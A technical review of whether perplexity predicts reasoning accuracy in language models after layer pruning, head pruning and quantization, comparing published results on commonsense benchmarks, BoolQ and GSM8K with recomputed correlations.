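Five copies of one model were compared on 1,000 questions, using one calibration seed. Kendall's tau between the perplexity and accuracy rankings is 0.60, where a positive value means that lower perplexity goes with higher accuracy. Perplexity orders 8 of the 10 pairs correctly (two-sided permutation p = 0.23), but only two of the four pairs whose perplexities are within 2 points of each other. Without model E, tau is 0.33. The copy with the lowest perplexity is 3 points less accurate than the best copy (paired standard error 0.9), while a randomly chosen copy is 4.6 points less accurate on average.

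## What happens to the rankings when whole layers are removed?

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers (also called blocks) with the same structure but different weights. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers, and Qwen3 8B has 36. Depth pruning deletes some of the layers and connects the rest. There are about 3.4 million ways to remove 7 layers out of 32, and 28 million ways to remove 9. That is too many to test, so researchers search for a good selection using a measure that takes little compute, often perplexity.

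Kim and colleagues removed either 7 or 9 layers from each of three models, Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, which makes six settings. In each setting, they ran seven search algorithms twice to choose the layers, once to minimize perplexity and once to minimize the *task likelihood margin*, a measure based on questions and answers. They then tested the pruned models without retraining them.

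### The search algorithms

The simplest algorithm, one-shot selection, deletes a single layer, measures the loss, puts the layer back, and repeats this for every layer. It then deletes the 7 or 9 layers whose individual removal did the least harm. *Shortened LLaMA* (2024) selects layers this way using perplexity, but always keeps the first and last few because deleting them severely damages a model.

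The weakness of one-shot selection is that the harm from deleting several layers isn't the sum of the individual harms. Two layers may do similar work, for example, so a model can lose either one but not both. Greedy iterative search allows for this by deleting one layer, scoring the remaining layers again, and repeating. Beam search does the same but keeps the five best partial selections at each step.

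The other four algorithms work with complete selections of layers. A genetic algorithm combines and mutates 16 selections over 10 generations. Bayesian optimization tries 200 selections, using earlier results to choose each new one. Constrained binary optimization (CBO), which Jansen, Rausch and colleagues (2026) introduced in *LLM Compression by Block Removal with Constrained Binary Optimization*, treats each layer as a switch and searches for the lowest-energy state of an equivalent disordered magnet. The last algorithm, fast-block-select, comes from a pruning method based on mutual information.

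### The task likelihood margin

The margin comes from Wee, Park and Lee (2025), in *Prompt-based Depth Pruning of Large Language Models*, who call it the task likelihood difference. Perplexity averages the loss over a whole text, including the question, and they wanted to count only the part that matters for the task. So they start with the average loss on the answer alone. For a question *x* and an answer *y* of *m* tokens, it is

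$$\text{tl}(x,y) = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\log p(y_j \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{j-1})$$

The margin is this loss for the right answer minus the same loss for a wrong one:

$$\text{margin} = \text{tl}(x, y_{\text{right}}) - \text{tl}(x, y_{\text{wrong}})$$

If a model's average loss per token is 1.2 on the right answer and 1.8 on the wrong one, the margin is −0.6. A lower margin is better, and a negative margin means the model gives the right answer a higher probability per token.

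The margin is closer to accuracy than perplexity is, but a model can have a better average margin and still answer fewer questions correctly. Suppose one model has margins of −0.2 and −0.2 on two yes-or-no questions, while another has −3.0 and +0.1. The second model's average is much better (−1.45 against −0.2), but its positive margin means it gets one question wrong, while the first model gets both right.

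Kim and colleagues measured perplexity during the search on 64 samples of 2,048 tokens from C4, the collection of web pages. They measured the margin on 128 questions from Commonsense170K, which Hu, Wang and colleagues (2023) built for *LLM-Adapters* from the training sets of eight commonsense benchmarks. The final accuracy test covered six of those benchmarks: HellaSwag, WinoGrande, ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, PIQA and BoolQ. The test questions were different, but only the search guided by the margin had used questions of the same kinds. "Reasoning" in this study therefore means commonsense multiple choice, with no multi-step arithmetic.

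### The reported correlations

In each setting, Kim and colleagues ranked the seven models by average perplexity and by average accuracy, then compared the two rankings using Spearman's rho. When the search minimized perplexity, the median rho over the six settings was −0.27 (range −0.78 to +0.11). When it minimized the margin, the median was +0.55 (range +0.20 to +0.78).

The −0.78 comes from Llama 3 8B with 7 layers removed. Perplexity here is the average over three text datasets (WikiText-2, C4 and LAMBADA). This report adds the last column, which is calculated from the published scores.

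| Search algorithm (minimizing perplexity) | Perplexity | Accuracy, six benchmarks (%) | BoolQ alone (%) | Accuracy without BoolQ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (dense model) | 10.18 | 74.58 | 82.26 | 73.04 |
| One-shot | 19.35 | 55.50 | 48.01 | 56.99 |
| Bayesian optimization | 19.35 | 55.50 | 48.01 | 56.99 |
| CBO | 19.61 | 57.44 | 45.96 | 59.73 |
| Genetic algorithm | 19.65 | 56.27 | 43.18 | 58.89 |
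| Greedy iterative | 19.90 | 56.95 | 58.65 | 56.61 |
| Beam search | 19.90 | 56.95 | 58.65 | 56.61 |
| Fast-block-select | 22.55 | 58.23 | 62.32 | 57.41 |

The models with the lowest perplexity have the lowest accuracy on the six benchmarks, and the model with the highest perplexity has the highest accuracy. Raw perplexity and accuracy have a correlation of +0.78, so the published −0.78 must mean that lower perplexity went with lower accuracy. This is an inference from the tables, but ranking the models from best to worst on each measure also reproduces the published median and the other end of the published range.

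The positive values for the margin are harder to check, because the accuracy tables for those models don't list perplexities. If the convention is the same, perplexity was a fair guide to accuracy except among models selected by a search for low perplexity, where it was a poor one.

### How much the −0.78 can bear

Judging by their scores, only five of the seven models in this setting are distinct. One-shot selection and Bayesian optimization found the same model, and greedy and beam search both found another. Counting each model once changes rho from −0.78 to −0.70, a correlation that could easily arise by chance with five models.

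The perplexities are also very close together. All but fast-block-select, six of the seven, lie within 0.55 of each other, while the dense model is more than 9 points away. This extreme range restriction comes from the design of the experiment, because seven algorithms that all minimize perplexity will tend to reach similar perplexities. Without fast-block-select, four distinct models remain and rho is −0.40.

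The ranking also depends on the text used to measure perplexity. On C4, greedy and beam search have the lowest perplexity (16.70), and one-shot selection is only slightly higher (16.71). On LAMBADA, one-shot selection is clearly lower, at 28.21 against 29.88. LAMBADA perplexities are larger, so they have more influence on the average. Ranking the models by C4 perplexity alone changes rho for the seven entries from −0.78 to −0.44.

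The perplexity gap between two pruned models can be much larger on one dataset than on another. When greedy search removed 9 layers from Llama 3.1 8B, the resulting model had a perplexity of 21.71 on C4, close to the best result of 21.28. Its perplexity on LAMBADA was 93.28, compared with 37.35 for the model found by beam search. The search measured perplexity only on C4, so it could not detect the poor result on LAMBADA.

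Each search used only one random seed, so nobody knows how much these correlations would change with another sample of C4 or another run of the genetic algorithm.

Perplexity failed to identify the most accurate of these models, and the value of −0.78 is not evidence in its favor. But that value can't support a general rule that lower perplexity makes reasoning worse.

### The effect of BoolQ

A bigger problem is that BoolQ scores in the table above range from 43 to 62 percent, a much wider spread than on any other benchmark. That 19-point range can move the six-benchmark average by 3.2 points, which is more than the difference between the best and worst models (2.7 points). So BoolQ largely determines which model ranks as most accurate.

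*BoolQ* (Clark, Lee and colleagues, 2019) reports that the right answer is "yes" for 62.31 percent of its yes-or-no training questions. A program that always answers "yes" would therefore score about 62 percent, and one that always answers "no" about 38. In the Llama 3 setting above, no perplexity-pruned model does meaningfully better than always answering "yes", and most do much worse. With 9 layers removed, three of the seven models score between 61.99 and 62.51 percent, and the CBO model scores 37.83 percent.

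Those numbers suggest that some of the pruned models have mostly stopped using the passage and give nearly the same answer every time. Confirming this would require counting their answers, but an experiment by Wee and colleagues also suggests it. They compared two pruned versions of Llama 3.1 8B that differed in one removed layer. Removing layer 29 instead of layer 30 lowered accuracy on BoolQ from 62.2 to 38.0 percent, while accuracy on PIQA and WinoGrande rose slightly. In a second comparison, BoolQ accuracy fell from 62.5 to 37.9 percent. Wee and colleagues suggest that layer 30 may hold knowledge relevant to BoolQ. But each pair of BoolQ scores adds up to almost exactly 100, as it would if one model nearly always answered "yes" and the other nearly always answered "no".

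If so, the difference between 62 and 38 percent is a poor measure of how well a model can reason. Both models have lost the ability that BoolQ is meant to test, and the one scoring 62 percent leans towards the more common answer.

Recomputing the correlations without BoolQ changes the picture in all six settings:

| Model | Layers removed | Distinct models | Rho, six benchmarks | Rho without BoolQ |
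|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 7 | 5 | −0.78 | +0.19 |
| Llama 3 8B | 9 | 6 | −0.42 | +0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 | 5 | −0.08 | +0.12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9 | 7 | −0.46 | +0.79 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 6 | −0.13 | +0.42 |
| Qwen3 8B | 9 | 5 | +0.11 | +1.00 |

The median rises from −0.27 to +0.42. On the five remaining benchmarks, lower perplexity tends to go with higher accuracy, although the relation is close to zero in two settings.

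This result also needs caution. Dropping a benchmark after seeing the scores makes it easy to get the answer one wants, and the new correlations come from the same five to seven models as the old ones. There is an independent reason for excluding BoolQ, which is that giving the same answer to every question beats many of the models on it. Still, an engineer whose users ask yes-or-no questions would care that one model gets 62 percent and another 43. But the main finding, that perplexity ranks depth-pruned models in roughly the wrong order, depends on one benchmark out of six.

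### Candidates that no one selected for perplexity

Range restriction would also help explain why the correlation was positive under the margin. Candidates chosen by a criterion other than perplexity should differ more in perplexity, and large differences are easier to rank by.

Lemoi, Tripathy and colleagues (2026), in *Output-Aware Block Influence*, give an example. They chose layers with five scores, none of which uses perplexity. The oldest, Block Influence, measures how much a layer rotates the vector that passes through it. The four new ones estimate how much of a layer's change reaches the model's output. After removing eight layers, Lemoi and colleagues measured perplexity on C4 and average accuracy over up to 18 tasks:

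| Score used to choose layers | Qwen3-8B: perplexity | Accuracy (%) | Llama-3.1-8B: perplexity | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation at the final layer | 40.7 | 44.7 | 35.8 | 37.9 |
| Rotation at the token scores | 57.2 | 37.4 | 30.0 | 31.2 |
| Block Influence | 202 | 38.2 | 4,204 | 30.9 |
| Size of change (two scores, same layers) | 52,330 | 29.1 | 21,163 | 25.0 |

Rho is +0.80 over the four distinct results for each of these models, and +0.70 over five results for a third model, Gemma-3-12B. These samples are again tiny, and much of the agreement comes from models so badly damaged that they would score poorly on any measure.

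Of the two best Llama candidates, the one with the lower perplexity (30.0 against 35.8) is 6.7 points less accurate. Perplexity and accuracy disagree substantially here even though both candidates are usable and the set of tasks is broader, so BoolQ can't fully explain such cases in general.

Perplexity also seems to track accuracy on some benchmarks, but not all, as one algorithm removes more layers. *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024) reports that in Llama-2 70B, HellaSwag accuracy fell and perplexity worsened with any amount of pruning, while accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, stayed roughly flat at first.

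### Which layers each objective removes

Kim and colleagues' argument includes the correlations, but their main claim is that a layer is redundant only relative to a calibration objective, which is the measure that the search minimizes together with the data used to calculate it. They argue for this functional view over what they call the structural view, which many pruning methods assume. In the structural view, some layers are inherently unnecessary, and a good enough score can be used to find them.

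The algorithms removed different layers under the two objectives. When they minimized perplexity on Llama 3 8B, they mostly removed two runs of neighboring layers, 9 to 12 and 22 to 26. The other two models showed similar clusters in the middle and towards the end. When the algorithms minimized the margin, they removed layers scattered through the network.

Kim and colleagues also claim that the choice of algorithm matters much less than the choice of objective. To compare two selections, they divide the number of layers that both delete by the number that at least one deletes. Two selections of 7 layers that have 5 in common delete 9 different layers in total, so their overlap is 5/9, or 0.56. These are the averages over all pairs of algorithms:

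| Model | Layers removed | Average overlap, minimizing perplexity | Average overlap, minimizing the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 7 | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| Llama 3 8B | 9 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3 8B | 9 | 0.39 | 0.55 |

These overlaps are far above chance, since two random selections of 7 layers out of 36 would share 1.4 layers on average, an overlap of about 0.11. But an overlap of 0.34 means two algorithms typically agree on only three or four of the 7 layers. In Qwen3 8B, two algorithms minimizing the same perplexity chose 7 layers each and had none in common. The algorithms agreed more when they minimized perplexity in the Llama models, but less in Qwen3.

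Some of the agreement may also arise because all seven algorithms use the same measurements of the effect of removing each layer on its own. Kim and colleagues did not run a version that starts from random selections.

### How much the objective changes accuracy

The choice of objective does not clearly affect accuracy more than the choice of algorithm. Changing the objective shifted average accuracy by at most 5.76 points, while changing the algorithm shifted it by up to 7.51. The 7.51-point difference occurred on Qwen3 8B with 9 layers removed and the margin as the objective, where Bayesian optimization reached 60.62 percent and the genetic algorithm 53.11. Kim and colleagues describe the usual effect of switching algorithms as 1 to 3 points, but on Llama 3.1 8B with 7 layers removed, the difference was 4.8 points.

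Longer searches did not reliably produce better models. On Llama 3 8B with 7 layers removed and the margin as the objective, one-shot selection took about 9 minutes and reached 57.99 percent. Bayesian optimization took 70 minutes and reached 60.90 percent, while beam search took almost four hours and reached 60.12 percent.

The objective's effect is easier to see benchmark by benchmark. These are accuracies for Llama 3 8B in percent, averaged over the seven algorithms:

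| Benchmark | 7 layers, perplexity | 7 layers, margin | 9 layers, perplexity | 9 layers, margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 62.6 | 59.6 | 56.5 | 50.9 |
| WinoGrande | 59.1 | 66.6 | 56.5 | 62.2 |
| ARC-Easy | 58.6 | 55.9 | 53.1 | 46.9 |
| ARC-Challenge | 34.5 | 37.4 | 32.4 | 34.2 |
| PIQA | 73.2 | 69.8 | 69.7 | 64.6 |
| BoolQ | 52.1 | 66.5 | 50.9 | 62.2 |
| All six | 56.7 | 59.3 | 53.2 | 53.5 |
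| Without BoolQ | 57.6 | 57.9 | 53.6 | 51.8 |

Minimizing the margin produced better models than minimizing perplexity for WinoGrande, ARC-Challenge and BoolQ, and worse models for HellaSwag, ARC-Easy and PIQA. The differences are often 5 points or more, so the choice of objective affects what the pruned model can do. But the margin's overall advantage comes almost entirely from BoolQ. Without BoolQ, the two objectives are nearly tied with 7 layers removed, and perplexity is 1.9 points ahead with 9 removed. This is surprising because the margin search used questions from these benchmarks' training sets. On Qwen3 8B with 7 layers removed, minimizing perplexity gave higher accuracy even with BoolQ included.

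The margin also does not reliably identify the best of its own candidates. The tables list a margin for each model, so its rank agreement with accuracy can be calculated as for perplexity, with a positive value again meaning that a better score goes with higher accuracy. In the order of the earlier tables, the six values are +0.42, +0.31, −0.53, +0.31, +0.41 and −0.44. These values are uncertain because, like the perplexity correlations, they come from few models, and because one-shot selection and fast-block-select have identical scores in every setting.

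When greedy search removed 7 layers from Qwen3 8B, the model's margin improved from −1.42 to −2.41 (lower is better), while its accuracy fell from 74.09 to 60.99 percent. The average margin can improve this way if the model becomes more extreme on the questions it still gets right, as in the two-question example above, but the published scores don't show whether that happened here.

### Objective or data?

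Perplexity on C4 and the margin on Commonsense170K differ in both the measure and the text used to compute it. Kim and colleagues changed both and acknowledge that their results show only the joint effect. A third search that minimizes perplexity on the commonsense questions would help separate the two effects. The measure would be responsible for the difference if this search's selections resembled those from C4, and the data would be responsible if they resembled those from the margin.

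Wee and colleagues ran a similar experiment on Llama 3.1 8B with 7 layers removed, using the same six benchmarks. Using one selection of layers for all tasks, chosen by perplexity on WikiText-2, gave an average accuracy of 57.24 percent. Selecting layers separately for each task, still by perplexity, raised the average to 59.32 percent. Replacing perplexity with the loss on the right answer raised it to 61.02 percent. So about 2.1 points came from adapting the selection to each task and 1.7 from changing the measure.

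The split is approximate. The paper's discussion of the results also gives 60.12 for the last figure, which would leave only 0.8 points for the measure. The experiment used the loss on the right answer alone, without subtracting the loss on a wrong one, so it didn't directly test the margin. Many users also can't have a separate model for each task. Still, the experiment suggests that much of perplexity's apparent failure may come from calculating it on the wrong text.

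### Does a layer's redundancy depend on the task?

Other studies support the broader claim that a layer can be dispensable for one purpose and important for another. In *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026) removed one layer at a time and measured the drop in accuracy above chance on several datasets. Because they used the same measure throughout, only the task varied. Removing layer 14 from OLMo, an open model, reduced its accuracy by about 41 percent on a mathematics dataset and 1 percent on a programming dataset. Removing layer 23 from Mistral raised accuracy on the mathematics dataset by about 25 percent and lowered it on the programming dataset by 6 percent.

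Earlier researchers concluded that the same layers are unimportant for every task. They measured importance by cosine similarity, which compares the vector entering a layer with the vector leaving it. Hinostroza and colleagues reproduced that uniform pattern with cosine similarity but not with accuracy. They also proved that the layer that changes its input least by cosine similarity can be essential, since later layers may amplify a tiny change.

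Redundancy depends only partly on the task, however. Wee and colleagues trained a small program, called a router, to choose which 7 layers of Llama 3.1 8B to skip for each question. It skipped layers 20, 26 and 27 more than 80 percent of the time on every benchmark, and almost never skipped layers 1 to 3 or 5 to 8. It skipped layer 4 more than 80 percent of the time for the ARC science questions, but less than 40 percent of the time for PIQA and WinoGrande. These results suggest that some layers can be removed with little loss on any of these tasks, that removing others hurts all of them, and that the choice of objective matters for the layers in between.

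The method used to choose which layer to remove matters even when perplexity is the only measure of success. *No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) compared ways of finding a removable layer in Qwen3-8B. Removing layer 7, chosen by a score for how similar two layers' internal representations are, raised perplexity by 9.6 percent. Removing layer 17, chosen by testing how much the model's predictions change when two layers are swapped, raised it by only 2.5 percent. With three layers removed, the increases were 24.3 and 10.2 percent, respectively.

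The way a benchmark collects its answers also affects how much damage it detects. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) reports the effects of removing layers from Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, scored both by the probability of the listed options and by having the model write out an answer. Removing middle and deep layers substantially lowered accuracy when the model had to generate its answer, and the probability scores greatly understated these drops. Evaluators usually score all six benchmarks in Kim and colleagues' experiment by probability, so the accuracies may miss some of the damage that layer removal does to generated answers.

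## Does perplexity track multi-step mathematical reasoning after pruning?

The commonsense benchmarks in the layer-removal experiments only require a model to rank a few given answers. GSM8K, a school arithmetic benchmark, requires it to write out a solution, and a mistake in any step usually makes the final answer wrong. Few studies report both perplexity and accuracy on written solutions for the same pruned models. In those that do, perplexity usually separates lightly damaged models from ruined ones, but models with similar perplexities can differ greatly in reasoning.

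### Choosing attention heads by loss

Mishra pruned attention heads from four models, two with 1.5 billion parameters and two with 7 billion. At each size, one was a reasoning model trained on solutions written by the much larger DeepSeek-R1 (a process called distillation), and the other was an ordinary Qwen2.5 model trained to follow instructions.

Mishra measured a head's importance by replacing its output with its average value and recording how much the model's loss rose. The loss can be measured on the tokens of a worked solution's chain of thought or on those of the final answer that follows, and Mishra compared the head rankings based on each.

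Loss on the final answer normally measures only how well the model copies, even though that answer alone determines the score, because the chain of thought has already stated the result ("12 × 4 = 48, so Mia has 48 beads"). In the distilled 1.5B model, the average loss on the answer tokens was 0.00065, equivalent to a probability of 99.9 percent. Without the chain of thought, the loss rose by 1.65 and the probability fell to about 19 percent.

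When the reasoning is in its context, the model can copy the answer after losing almost any single head, so almost every head looks unimportant. In the distilled 1.5B model, one head out of 336 accounted for 97 percent of the total importance, so the order of the other 335 was close to arbitrary.

Mishra then removed the lowest-ranked heads and tested the models on about 500 GSM8K problems. For each comparison, Mishra removed enough heads that pruning by chain-of-thought scores roughly halved the original accuracy. This meant removing 40 or 44 of the 336 heads in the 1.5B models and 118 of the 784 in the 7B models. The table shows the results of ranking the heads by the answer tokens instead.

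| Model | Accuracy lost (points) | 95% interval | Change in loss on the reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled, 1.5B | 27.6 | 18.8 to 37.3 | +3.18 |
| Ordinary, 1.5B | 32.2 | 26.4 to 38.6 | not reported |
| Distilled, 7B | −1.1 | −18.6 to 21.2 | −0.20 |
| Ordinary, 7B | 20.5 | −7.4 to 38.4 | −0.35 |

The accuracy losses at 1.5B are very large and appeared with all five calibration samples. These models scored roughly 31 and 37 percent when pruned by chain-of-thought scores, so losing another 28 or 32 points left them solving almost no problems. They also gave a recognizable final answer on only 56 to 64 percent of problems, compared with more than 97 percent when pruned by chain-of-thought scores.

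The copying effect can't fully explain these losses. As a control, Mishra ranked the heads by the answer tokens with the chain of thought removed, so that the model had nothing to copy. This was just as bad, and the distilled model lost 27.6 points while the ordinary one lost 35.9. Scoring the reasoning itself did help. Mishra also checked the two most similar published pruning methods and found that neither scores answers the way that failed here, so the result is a warning about a plausible mistake.

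### Loss and accuracy in the same experiment

The distilled 1.5B model's loss on the reasoning tokens rose by 3.18, which multiplies perplexity by about 24. Mishra writes in the abstract that perplexity "barely moves" when accuracy collapses, but that is not true of this model. Anyone comparing its two pruned versions by perplexity would have correctly rejected the worse one.

The evidence that perplexity and accuracy disagree comes from the ordinary 7B model, and it is inconclusive. Ranking heads by the answer tokens gave about 30 percent lower perplexity on the reasoning text, but accuracy was 20.5 points worse. However, Mishra ran only three calibration samples at 7B, and the interval for the accuracy gap includes zero. In the distilled 7B model, the version with the lower loss was also slightly more accurate, but that gap is far too uncertain to show that loss and accuracy agree.

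This was a relatively favorable test for perplexity because Mishra measured loss on mathematical reasoning rather than Wikipedia articles. It is therefore surprising that ranking heads by their effect on that loss led to a higher loss in both 7B models. One possible reason is that the effects of removing single heads, like those of removing single layers, do not sum to the effect of removing them together. Mishra found an extreme case among neurons, which are much smaller than heads. For all 50 groups of 100 neurons from the distilled 1.5B model, the sum of the individual effects predicted that removing the group would lower the loss, but removing it raised the loss in 45 cases.

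### Removing one layer at a time

*The Perplexity Trap*, a January 2026 post on a personal research blog, compares perplexity and GSM8K accuracy more directly. It removes each of the 32 layers in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B in turn, for 64 removals in total, and measures perplexity on WikiText-2 and accuracy on 100 GSM8K problems after each removal.

Spearman's rho between the change in perplexity and the change in accuracy was −0.083 for Llama and 0.073 for Mistral. If perplexity tracked accuracy, rho would be negative, because accuracy would fall as perplexity rose, but both values are too close to zero for the sign to matter. With 32 layers per model, the 95 percent intervals are roughly −0.42 to 0.27 for Llama and −0.28 to 0.41 for Mistral, which rule out a strong correlation but not a modest one.

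Perplexity could be a misleading guide to which layers were safe to remove. Removing layer 11 of Llama-3.1-8B raised perplexity by only 0.74, the smallest increase for any layer, but accuracy fell from 48 to 22 percent. Layers 10, 8, 12 and 9 had the next smallest increases, and removing any one of them lowered accuracy by 17 to 28 percentage points.

This study is small, and an accuracy measured on 100 questions has a standard error of about 5 points. That noise weakens any correlation and could explain the smaller losses in Mistral, where removing any one of the five layers whose removal raised perplexity least lowered accuracy by 7 to 13 points. It is unlikely to explain the 26-point drop at layer 11. The perplexities are also unusual. The post gives 15.31 for the intact Llama model, while *UNICOMP* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) reports 5.61 on the same dataset. The post may have used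 shorter passages, which raise perplexity.

Still, the five Llama layers are consecutive, from 8 to 12, which random errors would be unlikely to produce. Kim and colleagues' searches for low perplexity tended to remove layers 9 to 12 from the closely related Llama 3 8B. If the two models are alike in this respect, those searches were removing layers that matter for arithmetic, and none of the six benchmarks Kim and colleagues used would have detected this.

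Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) provide some independent support in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*. They also removed single layers from three models, and found that removing particular layers sharply lowered GSM8K scores while news summarization stayed mostly stable. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, removing layers near the middle caused mistakes in simple sums. They did not compare these drops with perplexity.

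Removing a quarter of the layers was much worse, cutting the Llama model's GSM8K accuracy from 79.3 to 0.9 percent. Retraining it on the original model's solutions only brought accuracy back to 51.5 percent. Kim and colleagues removed about as many layers and did not retrain, so their models could probably solve very few of these problems, even though they still answered more than half of the commonsense questions correctly.

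### The accuracy cliff

Mishra found that as pruning increases, accuracy on written solutions stays near its original level at first and then drops sharply. In the 1.5B models, the drop was so steep that a first series of tests found no version with between a quarter and a half of the original accuracy. Mishra had to remove heads one at a time to find any in that range.

A comparison of two pruning methods therefore depends on how much of the model the researcher removes. With light pruning, both methods look harmless, and with heavy pruning, both models score close to zero. In between, one model may still work while the other fails, which makes a small difference between the methods look large. Mishra's losses of 27.6 and 32.2 points come from this range.

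How well perplexity appears to work also depends on where the candidates fall relative to the cliff. If they are all still on the flat part, the differences in accuracy are mostly noise, which no proxy can predict. If they lie on both sides, almost any measure of damage will correlate with accuracy. Results near the edge are also likely to be unstable, since a different calibration sample may be enough to move a model across it. That could be why Mishra's results at 7B varied so much between samples.

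The position of the cliff depends on the task. Zhang, Kwek and colleagues (2025), in *When Reasoning Meets Compression*, used SparseGPT to remove increasing shares of the weights from a distilled reasoning model with 70 billion parameters. They tested it on AIME 2024 (a difficult mathematics competition for American high school students), FOLIO (deciding whether a conclusion follows from given statements) and Temporal Sequences (working out from a schedule when someone could have done something). These are the accuracies in percent:

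| Weights removed | AIME 2024 | FOLIO | Temporal Sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3 | 78.8 | 100.0 |
| 30% | 63.3 | 79.3 | 99.6 |
| 40% | 56.7 | 73.9 | 98.8 |
| 50% | 26.7 | 70.9 | 97.2 |
| 60% | 0.0 | 65.0 | 95.6 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 49.8 | 15.6 |
| 80% | 0.0 | 11.8 | 12.4 |

With 60 percent of its weights removed, the model scores nearly perfectly on one reasoning benchmark, but its AIME score falls from 63.3 to zero. Its perplexity on a given text is a single number, so it cannot reflect both results. AIME has only 30 problems and each score comes from one run, so a difference of 7 points means little, but this drop is far too large to be noise.

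GSM8K can itself be too easy to show the damage from compression. *Improving the Chain-of-Thought Compressibility of Pruned Reasoning Models via Long–Short Contrastive Pruning* (2026) reports a pruned model that lost only 1.9 points on GSM8K and 3.1 on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, but 14.0 on AIME. The average length of its reasoning on GSM8K also roughly doubled, from 386 to 799 tokens. Quantization can have the same uneven effect. In *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026), quantizing one reasoning model to 3 bits with GPTQ lowered its GSM8K score only from 91.1 to 90.1 percent, but its AIME score from 45.6 to 30.0.

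*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B-Base's GSM8K accuracy fell from 87.64 to 28.05 percent after pruning removed 70 percent of its weights, and to almost zero with further pruning. Factual recall declined more gradually. At 70 percent pruning, one sample solution still contained well-formed arithmetic but left out a step of the problem.

When pruning is heavy enough that accuracy drops sharply, a model may fail more by not finishing its solutions than by giving wrong answers. In *To Reason but Not to Stop*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested a pruned 7B reasoning model on MATH-500 problems that the original model could solve. When they increased pruning from 50 to 60 percent of the weights, the share of unfinished solutions rose from 3.8 to 16.8 percent, while the share of wrong answers rose only from 4.5 to 5.4 percent.

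### Pruning compared with quantization

On mathematical reasoning, the usual forms of quantization do much less harm than the usual forms of pruning. Von Rad and colleagues compared them on two instruction-following models. Their pruning methods were SparseGPT and Wanda, which removes the weights that are small or receive weak inputs. All scores are percentages:

| Copy | Llama-3.1-8B: HellaSwag | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-7B: HellaSwag | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
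|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.1 | 76.8 | 30.2 | 80.4 | 86.7 | 75.6 |
| Wanda, half the weights | 68.2 | 19.5 | 7.6 | 73.7 | 75.8 | 42.6 |
| SparseGPT, half the weights | 71.7 | 36.9 | 8.4 | 75.4 | 74.9 | 43.2 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 79.2 | 73.3 | 22.0 | 79.6 | 86.6 | 72.2 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 79.1 | 71.6 | 19.8 | 79.7 | 86.6 | 72.6 |
| SmoothQuant, 8-bit | 75.4 | 73.1 | 24.0 | 79.9 | 85.8 | 74.0 |

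The GSM8K scores have a 95 percent margin of error of about 3 points, so the gap between pruning and quantization is clear. The two pruned copies of Llama differ by 3.4 points on HellaSwag, the commonsense benchmark, but by 17.4 on GSM8K. Qwen loses much less than Llama on GSM8K, but it loses almost half its accuracy on the harder MATH-500.

Quantization also saves more disk space in this comparison. The 4-bit Llama copies each take up 5.40 GB. The pruned copies each take up 14.96 GB, the same as the original, because the software still stores the pruned weights as zeros.

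Zhang and colleagues found a similar gap with distilled reasoning models. Their 70B model scored 65.6 percent on AIME 2024 before compression, 66.7 after 4-bit GPTQ and 23.3 after SparseGPT removed half its weights. Quantization also sharply reduces accuracy at lower precision, especially in smaller models. With 3-bit GPTQ, the 70B model still scored 46.7 percent, but an 8B model fell from 42.2 to 11.1. That is not much better than the 6.7 percent it scored after AlphaPruning removed half its weights.

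Some of the harm from pruning comes from the choice of calibration data. Von Rad and colleagues calibrated SparseGPT on the usual C4 web text and, separately, on a mixture of mathematics and school science questions. Switching to the mixture raised the pruned Llama model's GSM8K accuracy from 36.9 to 55.0 percent, while its HellaSwag accuracy dropped by less than a point. The mixture included GSM8K questions, so part of the gain may be specific to that benchmark, but Qwen's accuracy on MATH-500 also rose, from 43.2 to 59.0 percent. In the 4-bit AWQ versions of the models, the same switch made no consistent difference to reasoning but lowered HellaSwag accuracy from 79.2 to 72.5 percent for Llama and from 79.6 to 54.7 percent for Qwen.

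Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, tested whether short questions can reveal which models have lost the ability to reason. They used seven kinds of damage, including pruning and quantization. Within each model, 16 short-answer tasks failed in nearly the same order whatever the damage. The pattern did not carry over reliably to tasks with long answers, such as multi-step reasoning and programming, where only 10 of 16 combinations of task and model kept their place in the order. Multi-step reasoning became more fragile under pruning. Short-answer tests therefore cannot safely replace tests in which the model writes full solutions.

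### Perplexity and GSM8K side by side

Von Rad and colleagues also measured WikiText-2 perplexity. For three reasoning models, their perplexities and GSM8K accuracies can be matched:

| Copy | Qwen3-32B: perplexity | GSM8K (%) | R1-Distill-Llama-8B: perplexity | GSM8K (%) | R1-Distill-Llama-70B: perplexity | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.02 | 71.72 | 13.15 | 71.04 | 5.26 | 92.95 |
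| GPTQ, 4-bit | 7.20 | 64.97 | 12.96 | 67.00 | 5.89 | 92.49 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 7.82 | 55.72 | 13.83 | 70.28 | 6.43 | 92.34 |
| SparseGPT, half the weights | 7.91 | 0.84 | 14.96 | 49.05 | 7.40 | 88.40 |
| Wanda, half the weights | 8.69 | 72.55 | 19.38 | 46.02 | 8.02 | 85.90 |

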